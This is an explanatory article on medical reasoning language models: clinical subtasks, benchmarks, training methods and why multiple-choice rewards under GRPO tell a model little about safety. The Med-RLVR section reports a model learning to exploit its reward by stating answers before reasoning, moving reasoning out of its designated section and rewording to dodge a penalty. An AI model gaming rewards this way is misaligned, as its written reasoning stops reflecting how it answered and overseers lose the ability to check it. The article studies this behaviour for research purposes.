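# Medical reasoning models: how well they generalise across clinical tasks, and why multiple-choice rewards fall short for safety

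## Medical reasoning models and the clinical tasks they are tested on

A medical reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out its reasoning before answering a medical question. Developers take a general-purpose model (the starting model) and train it on medical text, worked answers, or examination questions with known answers. Many of these models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, which matters where patient data is not allowed to leave the hospital. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, a model of about 31 billion parameters that the Korean internet company built for such hospitals.

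Examination questions provide much of the training data for medical reasoning models and most of their published scores. Hospitals also want to use the models to read records, calculate risk scores, choose drugs and take histories. It is still unclear how much training on examination questions improves performance on these tasks, and the effect depends a good deal on how each task is set up.

### One patient, four tasks

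*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the MedQA benchmark, includes the case of a 27-year-old man who has had painful urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancun. He controls his type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His temperature is 37.2 °C. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from those cells, but the urine culture is negative. The task is to identify the most likely cause of his symptoms.

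In the examination version the model also receives four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium. It is supposed to answer with a letter, which a program checks against the answer key. A random guess is right a quarter of the time. The options also make the question easier because the model only has to recognise chlamydia, not think of it, and does not have to rule out gonorrhoea, the obvious rival diagnosis, which is not listed. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 open medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that small models and medically trained ones often ignored the formatting instructions, and that GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph instead of a short answer. Their marking program therefore accepts either the letter or the text of the right option.

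NAVER turned the MedQA training questions into free-text questions by removing the options and keeping the text of the correct one as the reference answer. The marking program ignores capitals and punctuation but otherwise requires an exact match, so it accepts "Chlamydia trachomatis" but rejects "chlamydial urethritis", though a doctor would accept either. For a separate set of diagnosis cases, NAVER has a judge model (a second language model that marks answers) recheck the failures and pass those that differ from the reference only in surface form. Some questions, such as "Which of these is least likely?", can't be converted because they have no answer without the list of options.

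The same paragraph can also serve as a clinical note, from which the model fills in a form with fields for temperature, history of diabetes, blood in the urine and sexual history. *Thesis Proposal* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2026) includes this task as case report form filling. A program compares the entries with those of human annotators and computes F1, a score that drops when the model misses a finding or invents one. The task tests faithful reading rather than diagnosis, so the model must not record the mother's rheumatoid arthritis in the son's history.

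Finally, the man may say only that it hurts when he urinates, so the model has to ask for the other details. In *ProMed* (2025), the model uses each turn to ask one question or give its final answer, and it can ask at most ten questions. Another language model plays the patient, replies only from a fixed list of facts, and says "I don't know" when none of them applies. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) describes similar training data, which GPT-3.5 produced by rewriting MedQA questions as dialogues with follow-up questions. The trip to Cancun is an important detail in this case. In the examination text, the man admits to it "when asked about recent travel", but in a conversation the model would have to ask about travel itself.

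### The main kinds of clinical subtask

Each of these four is a different clinical subtask, meaning one kind of medical work with its own input and output. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 121 such tasks, compiled with 29 clinicians, under five headings: decision support, note writing, communication with patients, research assistance and administration. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks tasks by the competence they demand, on five levels from recognising medical terms to managing a changing case in conversation.

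Sorting by topic or competence can mislead, however. Peng and colleagues place MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice examination questions, on their fourth level alongside treatment planning, although the model's whole output is one letter. NAVER sorts its training tasks by expected output and available feedback instead. For anyone training a model this is the more useful scheme, because the feedback determines what reward a program can compute. The main kinds look like this:

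| Subtask | Input | Output | Usual check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination question | Case or factual question with options | Option letter | Match with the key | MedQA (Jin and colleagues) |
| Diagnosis without options | Case presentation | Name of a disease | Text match or judge model | MedCaseReasoning (NAVER) |
| Extraction | Clinical note and a list of items | Completed form | F1 against annotators' entries | E3C forms (Ferrazzi and colleagues) |
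| Calculation | Patient note and a clinical formula or score | Number or date | Exact match, or within 5% | MedCalc-Bench (Warner and colleagues) |
| Billing codes | Clinical note | Diagnosis codes | F1 against the recorded codes | MIMIC-IV Billing Code (Bedi and colleagues) |
| Error correction | Note that may contain a mistake | The error and its correction | Error flag, judge model | MEDEC (Warner and colleagues) |
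| Choice of drug or procedure | Hospital record with the decision hidden | One or more of eight options | Match with the record | MR-Bench (Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*) |
| Note writing | Transcript of a consultation | Structured note | Judge models | ACI-Bench (Warner and colleagues) |
| Advice | Conversation with a patient or clinician | Next reply | Judge model with a rubric | HealthBench (NAVER) |
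| History-taking | Simulated patient | Questions, then a diagnosis | Judge model | AgentClinic (Warner and colleagues) |

Scores from different rows are not directly comparable. In Bedi and colleagues' tests, nine models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 0.74 and 0.85 on note writing and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration. The gap may reflect the models' ability, but it may also reflect marking, since a judge can give partial credit for a mediocre note while a wrong billing code gets no credit.

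### How developers train a medical model

Continued pretraining is the route closest to how language models are first trained. The model reads a large body of medical text, such as journal articles, drug descriptions and patient records, and learns to predict each next word. The text itself supplies the target, so nobody has to write questions or answers. Ferrazzi and colleagues assembled about 2.4 billion words in English, Spanish and Italian for this step, compared with 4 million words for teaching their tasks by example. The model learns terminology and facts but no particular way of answering, so developers usually add one of the other routes.

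Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs an input with a good response, and training makes that response more probable, word by word. The response can be a letter, a completed form or several paragraphs of reasoning. Google's Med-PaLM models learned from answers that medical experts had written or verified, which Ren and colleagues treat as the gold standard for this kind of data. Expert time is expensive, though. Imitation is also imprecise, because the standard training objective gives the word that names the drug no more weight than the words around it.

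Distillation is supervised fine-tuning in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes the answers that the student model learns from. NAVER, for example, simulated 50,000 clinicians' requests and had Kimi-K3, a much larger model, write a reasoning trace and a reply to each. The method is cheap and scales well, but the student can copy the teacher's mistakes along with its skill, so some developers filter the training data. HuatuoGPT-o1's developers, for example, had a teacher model validate the reasoning before the student learned from it. The term also covers "on-policy distillation", in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives feedback on each token (a word or piece of a word).

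Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not need examples of reasoning. The model produces several answers to a question, a program checks each one against the known solution, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. When the program compares option letters, the reward is called a multiple-choice reward, typically one point for the right letter and zero otherwise. AlphaMed developed step-by-step reasoning from rule-based rewards on multiple-choice questions, without reasoning from a teacher model. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.230 on the difficult MedXpertQA questions, compared with 0.129 for its starting model, Llama 3.1 8B. On JMED, a Chinese-language set of clinical cases, AlphaMed scored 0.294, below the starting model's 0.425.

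Developers combine these routes. NAVER trained separate specialist models and then merged them into one, because training for one kind of task tended to lower scores on another. It used RLVR for tasks with a reference answer, and distillation followed by rubric-based rewards for conversations.

The fair comparison for any medical model is its starting model, since a newer starting model can hide the effect of the medical training. Ren and colleagues compared thirteen open medical models with general-purpose models of under 10 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, which had no special medical training, had the highest average score, 0.660. The best medical model, built on an older Llama model, averaged 0.613.

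### The examination benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in almost every paper on the subject:

- MedQA: 12,723 English questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, with four options each (there are Chinese sets too).
- MedMCQA: more than 180,000 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance examinations and mock tests, with explanations, as the paper *MedMCQA* (2022) describes.
- MedXpertQA: 4,460 questions at licensing or specialist-board level, from Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*; the 2,450 text-only test questions have ten options each.
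- The health part of MMLU-Pro: 823 questions from a general test of many subjects, with up to ten options.
- HealthBench: 5,000 conversations with lay users or health professionals, in which the model writes the next reply and a judge model marks it against criteria that physicians wrote.

HealthBench is the odd one out, since it has no options and no single right answer.

MedQA is almost saturated. The best system of 2020 answered 36.7% of the US questions correctly. In November 2026 NAVER measured Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro at between 96.3% and 96.5%. Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA in response to this kind of saturation, and removed any question that one of their weaker screening models got right four times out of four. Claude Opus 5 scored 62.3% on it, GPT-5.6-sol 59.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.3%. On the hard subset of HealthBench, Gemini came last of the three with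 23.1, far behind Claude Opus 5 at 42.3 and KMed-31B at 51.5. Longer replies tend to satisfy more criteria and these HealthBench scores are not corrected for length, so some of KMed-31B's lead could come from longer replies. Even so, Gemini's scores show that a model can be excellent at hard exam questions and still be mediocre at replying to people.

Examination questions became the standard material partly because examiners had already written them, with answers, to test doctors. Jin and colleagues gathered the questions for MedQA from real and mock examinations that were free online. They meant MedQA as a test of searching textbooks for evidence, and supplied 18 textbooks for the US questions. Patient records are much harder to get. Of the 35 benchmarks in Bedi and colleagues' suite, 14 are private and seven require approval.

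The tasks differ in how much training data they have. In Warner and colleagues' open collection, MedMCQA has 182,822 training examples, MedCalc-Bench has 10,543 and the note-correction set MEDEC has 2,189. MedDialog, a collection of patient–doctor conversations, is larger than any of them but has no answer key.

Checking a multiple-choice answer letter is also free and gives the same result every time. When a model grades the replies instead, the score can depend on which model is the judge. Ren and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge of one model's HealthBench replies, and the score for the same replies rose from 0.247 to 0.420.

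Bedi and colleagues cite a review which found that about 64% of healthcare evaluations of language models covered only licensing examinations and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records. Some examination questions are also flawed. Ren and colleagues found MedQA items that refer to an image the model never receives, and they cite earlier work that found wrong answer keys.

### Accuracy, consistency and safety

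Most of these scores are averages, and an average leaves out two things a hospital would want to know.

Average accuracy is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. Consistency is whether the model gives the same answer when the wording, option order or answer format changes but the medical content does not. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings may have missed the same 20 both times, or an entirely different 20 each time. In the second case, rewording changed whether it answered 40 of the questions correctly, but its accuracy stayed the same. Changes in presentation can also affect average accuracy. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options in M-ARC, a set of 100 questions designed to catch inflexible reasoning, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with two points when the order was fixed.

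Safety concerns how often errors could harm a patient, and how badly. If a model answers "syphilis" for the man with painful urination, he may get the wrong antibiotic and come back a week later. If it answers "lupus", he could receive steroids, which raise blood sugar, even though he has type 1 diabetes and an untreated infection. Both errors lower accuracy by the same amount. A model that corrects several harmless errors but adds a dangerous one could therefore become more accurate and less safe.

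An answer key alone cannot measure how severe an error is. The developers of Med-PaLM used panels of physicians to assess long answers. Clinicians consider potential for harm, among other criteria, in such reviews, but the reviews are slow and expensive. Benchmark design can help somewhat. In the medication task of MR-Bench, Ren and colleagues deliberately chose many of the wrong options because they interact dangerously with the right one or are otherwise contraindicated. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.544 on this task and Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.550, but these scores don't show how many of the wrong choices would have hurt someone.

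## How a multiple-choice reward trains a medical model

In reinforcement learning on exam questions, the model answers a question and the training program marks the answer and adjusts the model, repeating this thousands of times. The training includes no examples of good reasoning, so the model can learn about reasoning only from the mark on the single letter it chose.

### One training step

In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaMed with about the simplest version of this cycle. In the earlier example of the 27-year-old man with painful urination, the model receives the case with its four options and writes eight separate replies, each of which should end with a letter inside a box command. The replies differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A parser (a short program that looks for a fixed pattern) extracts the boxed letter from each reply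 and compares it with the answer key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so a reply that names chlamydia in words but omits the box earns nothing.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reply with the other replies to the same question and gives it an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

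If three of the eight replies choose chlamydia, the correct answer, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct reply gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong reply gets (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about −0.77. The three correct replies get the same value even if one reasoned from the white blood cells and the negative culture, another crossed out the other options because they looked odd, and the third guessed.

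Training now raises the probability of every token in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on how far each token's probability can move at once. All the tokens in a reply share one advantage, so a false statement about the urine culture also becomes more likely if the answer letter after it was right. AlphaMed's version of the formula also divides by the reply's length, so a lucky one-sentence guess gets a stronger push per token than a careful page of reasoning. AlphaMed trained for 300 steps, each covering 64 questions and 512 replies, which is roughly one pass through its 19,178 questions.

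The advantage depends on how the other replies did:

| Correct replies out of eight | Advantage of each correct reply | Advantage of each wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

When all eight replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness in mathematics training, because a model most needs to learn from the problems where every attempt fails.

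Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the blind spot because lucky guesses are rewarded. A model that picks at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Even a question far beyond its ability will therefore usually produce a "correct" reply, and if there is only one, that reply gets the largest advantage in the table. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) note in *G3PO* that this advantage grows with the number of replies per question.

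### Right letter, wrong reasoning

In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of sampled replies to MedQA questions reached the right letter through flawed reasoning. A multiple-choice reward would treat these replies as correct. The replies came from two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model judged the reasoning, and people checked its verdicts. The figure is rough because the sample was small (200 pairs of replies).

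Guo and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can choose the right letter after flawed reasoning. They write the chance of this as (1 − λ)s + λ/n, where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to favour the right option anyway, for instance because the others are obviously wrong. Adding options lowers only the guessing term, λ/n. To lower s, an examiner has to write wrong options that a model with flawed reasoning would choose.

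Researchers tested how the choice of wrong option affects training by cutting questions from the general MMLU-Pro test down to two options, the right one and one wrong one. Llama scored 49.4% on the ten-option test after training with the least tempting wrong option, and 53.2% after training with the most tempting one. The gap was wider for Qwen2-7B, which scored 39.9% and 47.0% respectively. When the wrong options were weak, the models' replies became shorter during training and the share of questions they always got right rose quickly, as one would expect if they had learned that they could skip the reasoning.

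Some developers, including those of Kimi k1.5, discard multiple-choice questions or convert them to open ones. Guo and colleagues kept the format and had a model rewrite the weak wrong options in MedQA, which cut the share of rewarded but flawed replies to 11%. Llama averaged 49.5% on five medical tests after training on the original questions, 50.5% after training on the same questions without options, and 51.9% after training with the rewritten options. The differences are small, but Qwen2-7B also scored highest with the rewritten options.

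In a related experiment, *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, a 2026 paper on medical question answering, replaced the answer key with a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own replies. It used the same questions in two formats, free text and four-option multiple choice. With multiple choice, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because different faulty arguments often reached the same letter and training reinforced it. An answer key prevents this collapse because wrong answers get no reward, even when most replies agree on them, but faulty arguments that reach the right letter still get the full reward.

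### Med-RLVR, an early experiment

*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was among the first attempts at this kind of training in medicine. It started from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with no instruction training, and used 10,178 questions from the original version of MedQA, which has more than four options per question. A reply scored −1 for the wrong format, 0 for a wrong letter and 1 for the right letter. The training used PPO, an older method related to GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group mean.

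On the MedQA test questions, Med-RLVR scored about the same as a model trained from the same starting point by supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, which neither model had trained on, Med-RLVR scored about 8 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning relied on shortcuts, while reinforcement learning produced reasoning that carried over to new questions.

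The comparison isn't quite even, though. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer without reasoning, so some of the 8 points may come from thinking before answering. A model fine-tuned on worked reasoning would have been a stronger baseline.

The replies changed a good deal during training, and Zhang and colleagues describe six stages:

1. The model reasons briefly but ignores the required format.
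2. It follows the format and becomes very wordy.
3. It keeps to the format and reasons more concisely.
4. It gives the answer away at the start of the reasoning ("The correct answer is C") and explains it afterwards, if at all.
5. It moves the step-by-step reasoning in front of the section meant for it, and puts little more than the answer inside.
6. It returns to short explanations in the right place, though some replies still exploit the reward.

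The fourth stage, in which the model reveals its answer before explaining it, matters most for anyone who hopes to check a model's reasoning. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced it. Zhang and colleagues had not seen reports of this behaviour in mathematics or programming, and suspect that it comes from having the candidate answers in the prompt. When they penalised it, the model's output shifted to other wordings that still revealed the answer early. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly.

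They also tried deducting points for wrong letters, but accuracy fell slightly and the model more often revealed its answer early. Under GRPO with only two possible rewards, such a penalty would have no effect, because rewards of −1 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

Even the better stages contain some poor reasoning. In one example from the third stage, a 65-year-old man with chest pain, high blood pressure and asthma needs a drug in addition to aspirin. The model writes that he should receive aspirin, clopidogrel and beta-blockers, but then rejects propranolol, a beta-blocker, with the same stock sentence it uses to reject spironolactone. It never mentions his asthma, the real reason to avoid propranolol. These flaws don't affect the reward as long as the model chooses the right letter.

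Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of the model checking its own work, a behaviour other researchers had reported in mathematics. Its reasoning was also much shorter than is usual in mathematics. They think examination questions may require less reasoning.

### AlphaMed and the choice of questions

AlphaMed applied the same idea to larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which could already follow instructions. These models also had no worked reasoning to imitate. Most of the paper, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, is about which questions to train on.

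The developers had Llama 3.1 8B answer every candidate question five times and sorted the questions into six levels, from level 1 (all five answers right) to level 6 (all five wrong). Of the MedQA training questions, 1,970 fell into level 1 and 4,393 into level 6. For a first test, they drew 200 questions per level from each of three sources and trained a separate model on each source's 1,200 questions.

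The gain clearly depended on where the training questions came from. On six medical tests, the starting model averaged 50.8%. Training on 1,200 questions from MedQA raised the average to 59.0%, from MedMCQA to 57.4%, and from PubMedQA, a set of yes/no questions about research abstracts, to 55.7%. Doubling the number of questions added about a point for MedQA and MedMCQA and nothing for PubMedQA. Adding PubMedQA questions to a mixture of the other two made the result worse.

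Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the "informativeness" of the training questions. A program generated the PubMedQA training questions from abstracts and took the answers from cues such as negation, so many are noisy or easy. The model's reward on them levelled off after about 20 steps. After that, most groups of replies were all correct or all incorrect, so the model learned little from them. They propose question length as a rough measure of informativeness, because MedQA has the longest questions. This is plausible, but it rests on three datasets that also differ in origin, subject and answer-key quality.

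The effect of question difficulty depended on the test. Training on the hardest questions (levels 5 and 6) gave the best results on MedXpertQA but worse results on the other tests. Scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA peaked when training stopped at moderate difficulty. The final training set therefore mixed all the MedQA questions with MedMCQA questions from every level.

With that set, the 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed improved from 58.7% to 76.2% on MedQA and from 13.0% to 22.1% on MedXpertQA. Its average over the six tests was 61.4%. Training on the first 1,200 questions had already produced more than three quarters of the gain, and training on sixteen times as many added only 2.4 points.

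AlphaMed also slightly outscored models of similar size that were trained on a stronger model's reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 72.6% on MedQA, and m1-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 75.8%.

Some of the improvement over the starting model may come from the model writing out its reasoning. In the same results, a prompt to think step by step raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 42.6% to 52.6% on the medical part of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, without further training. The Llama scores are reported without such a prompt.

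Other groups have had smaller gains from much the same reward. Guo and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MedQA with GRPO, and its score on that benchmark rose from 59.1% to 62.1%. Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 23,500 medical questions and raised its score from 59.8% to 64.4%. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter AlphaMed model, which scored only 60.8%. But when Ren and colleagues independently tested the 8-billion-parameter AlphaMed model, they found almost exactly the reported improvement on MedXpertQA. So the gain seems real for that model, but a developer who copies the reward may not gain 17 points.

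### Fleming-R1 and staged training on hard cases

If easy questions eventually stop teaching the model, one remedy is to change the questions during training. In *Scaling is Not All You Need*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026) did this for Fleming-R1, a pair of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used both public examination questions and synthetic ones. To make the synthetic questions, a program collected more than 100,000 medical entities and their relations from Wikipedia, hid parts of the resulting network and turned the gaps into questions, with an emphasis on rare diseases and uncommon drugs. The wrong options were meant to be plausible, such as a competing diagnosis that shares the main symptoms but differs in one laboratory result.

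Training for the smaller model, Fleming-R1-7B, began with distillation. GPT-OSS-120B received each question with its answer and generated reasoning to connect the two, revising it for the hardest cases. Fleming-R1-7B then trained on about 103,000 of these examples. The larger model skipped this step because its starting model, Qwen3-32B, could already reason.

Reinforcement learning then had two stages. The first used easy and moderate questions until progress slowed. For the second, the developers tested the model on the whole dataset and trained it on two questions it kept getting wrong for every one it got right. They also sampled more replies per question, which makes it more likely that at least one is correct.

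Their reward depended only on the final answer and format. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so in the worked example correct replies would get +0.625 and wrong ones −0.375, and a lone correct reply would get +0.875 instead of +2.65.

Because Liu, Shu and colleagues report scores after each stage, it is possible to see where the improvement came from. These are percentages, with the average taken over nine medical tests:

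| Model and stage | MedQA | MedXpertQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, starting model | 59.9 | 12.0 | 55.4 |
| 7B, after distillation | 67.2 | 16.1 | 58.5 |
| 7B, after first RL stage | 69.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| 7B, after second RL stage | 75.1 | 19.1 | 63.4 |
| 32B, starting model | 87.0 | 26.0 | 72.9 |
| 32B, after first RL stage | 88.4 | 27.7 | 74.5 |
| 32B, after second RL stage | 89.3 | 30.3 | 75.4 |

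For the smaller model, distillation accounts for more than half of the improvement on MedXpertQA and nearly half on MedQA. The hard cases in the second stage helped too, but that stage also added more training and more replies per question. Without a run that spent the same effort on ordinary questions, it's hard to say how much selecting hard cases contributed. The larger model gained much less, presumably because its starting model, Qwen3-32B, had already had a lot of reasoning training. On JMED, the Chinese set of clinical cases, the larger model scored slightly lower than Qwen3-32B (68.7% against 69.3%).

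Liu, Shu and colleagues also checked how often correct answers came with flawed reasoning. On MedXpertQA, a judge model flagged a major flaw in 8.4% of Fleming-R1-7B's correct answers, compared with 19.8% for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. On MedQA, the figures were 6.9% and 9.2%. They treat these as rough indications because the judge model can misinterpret valid clinical reasoning. The reward did not score the reasoning, so the filtered examples from the distillation stage may partly explain Fleming-R1-7B's lower rates.

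None of these models performs close to the best current ones. The 61 models that Warner and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 78.4% on MedQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA, and AlphaMed's 8-billion-parameter version scored slightly below those averages. Fourteen models in *From Small to Large* (2026) ranged from 67.5% to 94.7% on MedQA. AlphaMed's 70-billion-parameter version scored 32.6% on MedXpertQA, below the 43% that *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists for human experts who were not yet licensed.

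### New ability or sharper sampling?

A model whose score rises from 59% to 76% may have learned to solve new questions, or it may be more consistently solving questions it previously got right only on some attempts. Either is progress for a hospital that asks each question once. The difference matters to a developer because the second kind of progress stops once the model reliably solves every question it could already solve occasionally.

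Researchers sample many answers to each question to try to tell whether training gave the model new abilities or made its existing ones more reliable. Accuracy@1 is the share of questions the model gets right with a single answer. Pass@K is the share for which at least one of K sampled answers is right. If training raises Accuracy@1 but not Pass@K, it has mostly improved reliability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. Distillation, by contrast, improved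 results across the whole range of attempts, as one might expect when a student model sees solutions it would never have written itself.

In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared three models on twelve image classification tasks recast as multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the starting model, OctoMed had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on medical data, and QoQ-Med had been trained by reinforcement learning. OctoMed had a higher Accuracy@1 than the starting model on all twelve tasks, and its Pass@K also rose. QoQ-Med improved on only five, and its Pass@K often fell.

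A model can do much worse on multiple-choice questions than its internal image features would allow. On blood cell images, a simple classifier using the starting model's features identified 96% of the cells correctly, but the model itself chose the right answer letter only 13% of the time. OctoMed chose the right letter 76% of the time, and QoQ-Med 14%.

OctoMed and QoQ-Med came from different developers and used different training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Jeddi and colleagues therefore ran reinforcement learning themselves on one task from each of three kinds of imaging, starting once from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and once from OctoMed. Accuracy@1 rose on the training task and often on closely related ones. The size of the gain depended on Pass@16 before training. There was little change on a different kind of image, and Pass@16 sometimes fell, especially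 when training started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

However, guessing can inflate Pass@K on multiple-choice questions. With four options and 16 attempts, random guessing gets at least one right answer on 99% of questions, and with two options on almost all of them. A high Pass@16 may therefore reflect varied guessing, and a drop after training may only mean that the model has settled on one answer. Yue and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their visual tests and checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand, because lucky answers become more common with more attempts. Supervised fine-tuning still does better on Accuracy@1, which doesn't have this problem.

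It is also unsettled whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities more broadly. Pronesti and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who argue that the apparent lack of new ability comes from the metric, and who find real gains when they also take the reasoning into account. Cai and colleagues raised Pass@256 in mathematics by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But in each round, their method first had a teacher model write solutions for about 20 problems at the edge of the student's ability. The new ability may well have come from the teacher, and reinforcement learning may then have made it reliable.

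AlphaMed's training seems to have sharpened abilities the model already had more than it added medical knowledge. Most of the gain came from 1,200 questions, which can't contain much medicine. Training only on level 1 questions, which the starting model had answered correctly in all five attempts, was enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA. Liu, Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the benchmarks measure real progress in reasoning.

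Jeddi and colleagues suggest that developers measure Pass@K first. If it is low, they recommend supervised fine-tuning on relevant data until the model finds the right answer at least sometimes, and only then reinforcement learning. They tried this with OctoMed and 8,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images, and its average on six benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. Because each question has so few options, developers would need to set the threshold for Pass@K well above what guessing achieves.

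## What a multiple-choice reward cannot tell a model about safety

The argument that a multiple-choice reward tells a model too little about safety consists of five separate claims:

- A harmless error and a dangerous one earn the same reward.
- Admitting uncertainty never earns more than guessing.
- A right letter earns the full reward even after bad reasoning.
- The options list the candidate diagnoses, which a clinician would have to think of.
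- The case description supplies the facts, which a clinician would have to seek out.

### Harmless and dangerous errors

Suppose two models answer the same 100 cases. Model A makes ten errors, all harmless, such as naming the second-best cream for a rash. Model B makes eight errors, but four of them are dangerous, such as giving penicillin to a patient with a serious allergy to it. Accuracy is 0.90 for A and 0.92 for B, so a developer who goes by accuracy picks B. If each correct answer earns one point and 5 points are subtracted for each dangerous error, A scores 90 and B scores 92 − (4 × 5) = 72. Any penalty above half a point would put A ahead, because B leads by only two points and has four dangerous errors.

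The value of such penalties depends on how much real errors differ in harm. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions. Raters judged 72% of 572 wrong answers to be moderately or highly severe, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the 72% figure is weak evidence.

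A more careful procedure can do better. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, with an average of three ratings per action. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the ratings were within two points of each other.

A developer could use ratings like these to subtract more reward for worse errors, but the ratings are expensive to collect. AlphaMed's 19,178 training questions have about 57,500 wrong options, so three ratings for each would require more than 170,000 specialist judgements. Language models could do the rating more cheaply. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a jury of models flagged 13.4% of one model's replies to MedQA cases as critically harmful, compared with 2.9% of its replies on PubMedQA. But the jurors'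 scores differed widely. One scored social harm at about twice the jury's average, and another scored informational harm at 0.4 times the average.

Choosing the weights also requires judgement. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which scores advice on cancer treatment, assigns 0.30 to approving an unsupported therapy and 0.20 to recognising that information is missing. Another team could reasonably choose other weights and rank the same models differently.

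Under GRPO, which scores each reply relative to the others in its group, penalising one dangerous reply can make a milder error slightly more likely. Suppose that, of eight replies about the man with painful urination, three choose chlamydia, four syphilis and one lupus. The developer gives 1 point for chlamydia, 0 for syphilis and −5 for lupus, because steroids could harm him. The mean reward is then −0.25, so the syphilis replies get an advantage of +0.13 even though they are wrong, while the chlamydia replies get +0.67 and the lupus reply −2.56.

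### Why guessing always pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect to score

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

if it answers. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
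| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row is the ordinary multiple-choice reward, under which any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes. In the second row, a blind guess among four options breaks even on average. Some examinations for people also deduct marks for wrong answers, including NEET, the entrance test for Indian medical schools.

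Under AlphaMed's reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Whenever another reply in the group is right, training makes the model less likely to admit that it doesn't know. Penalising wrong answers changes this only if the model also has a way to abstain, and Zhang and colleagues tested such a penalty without giving the model that option.

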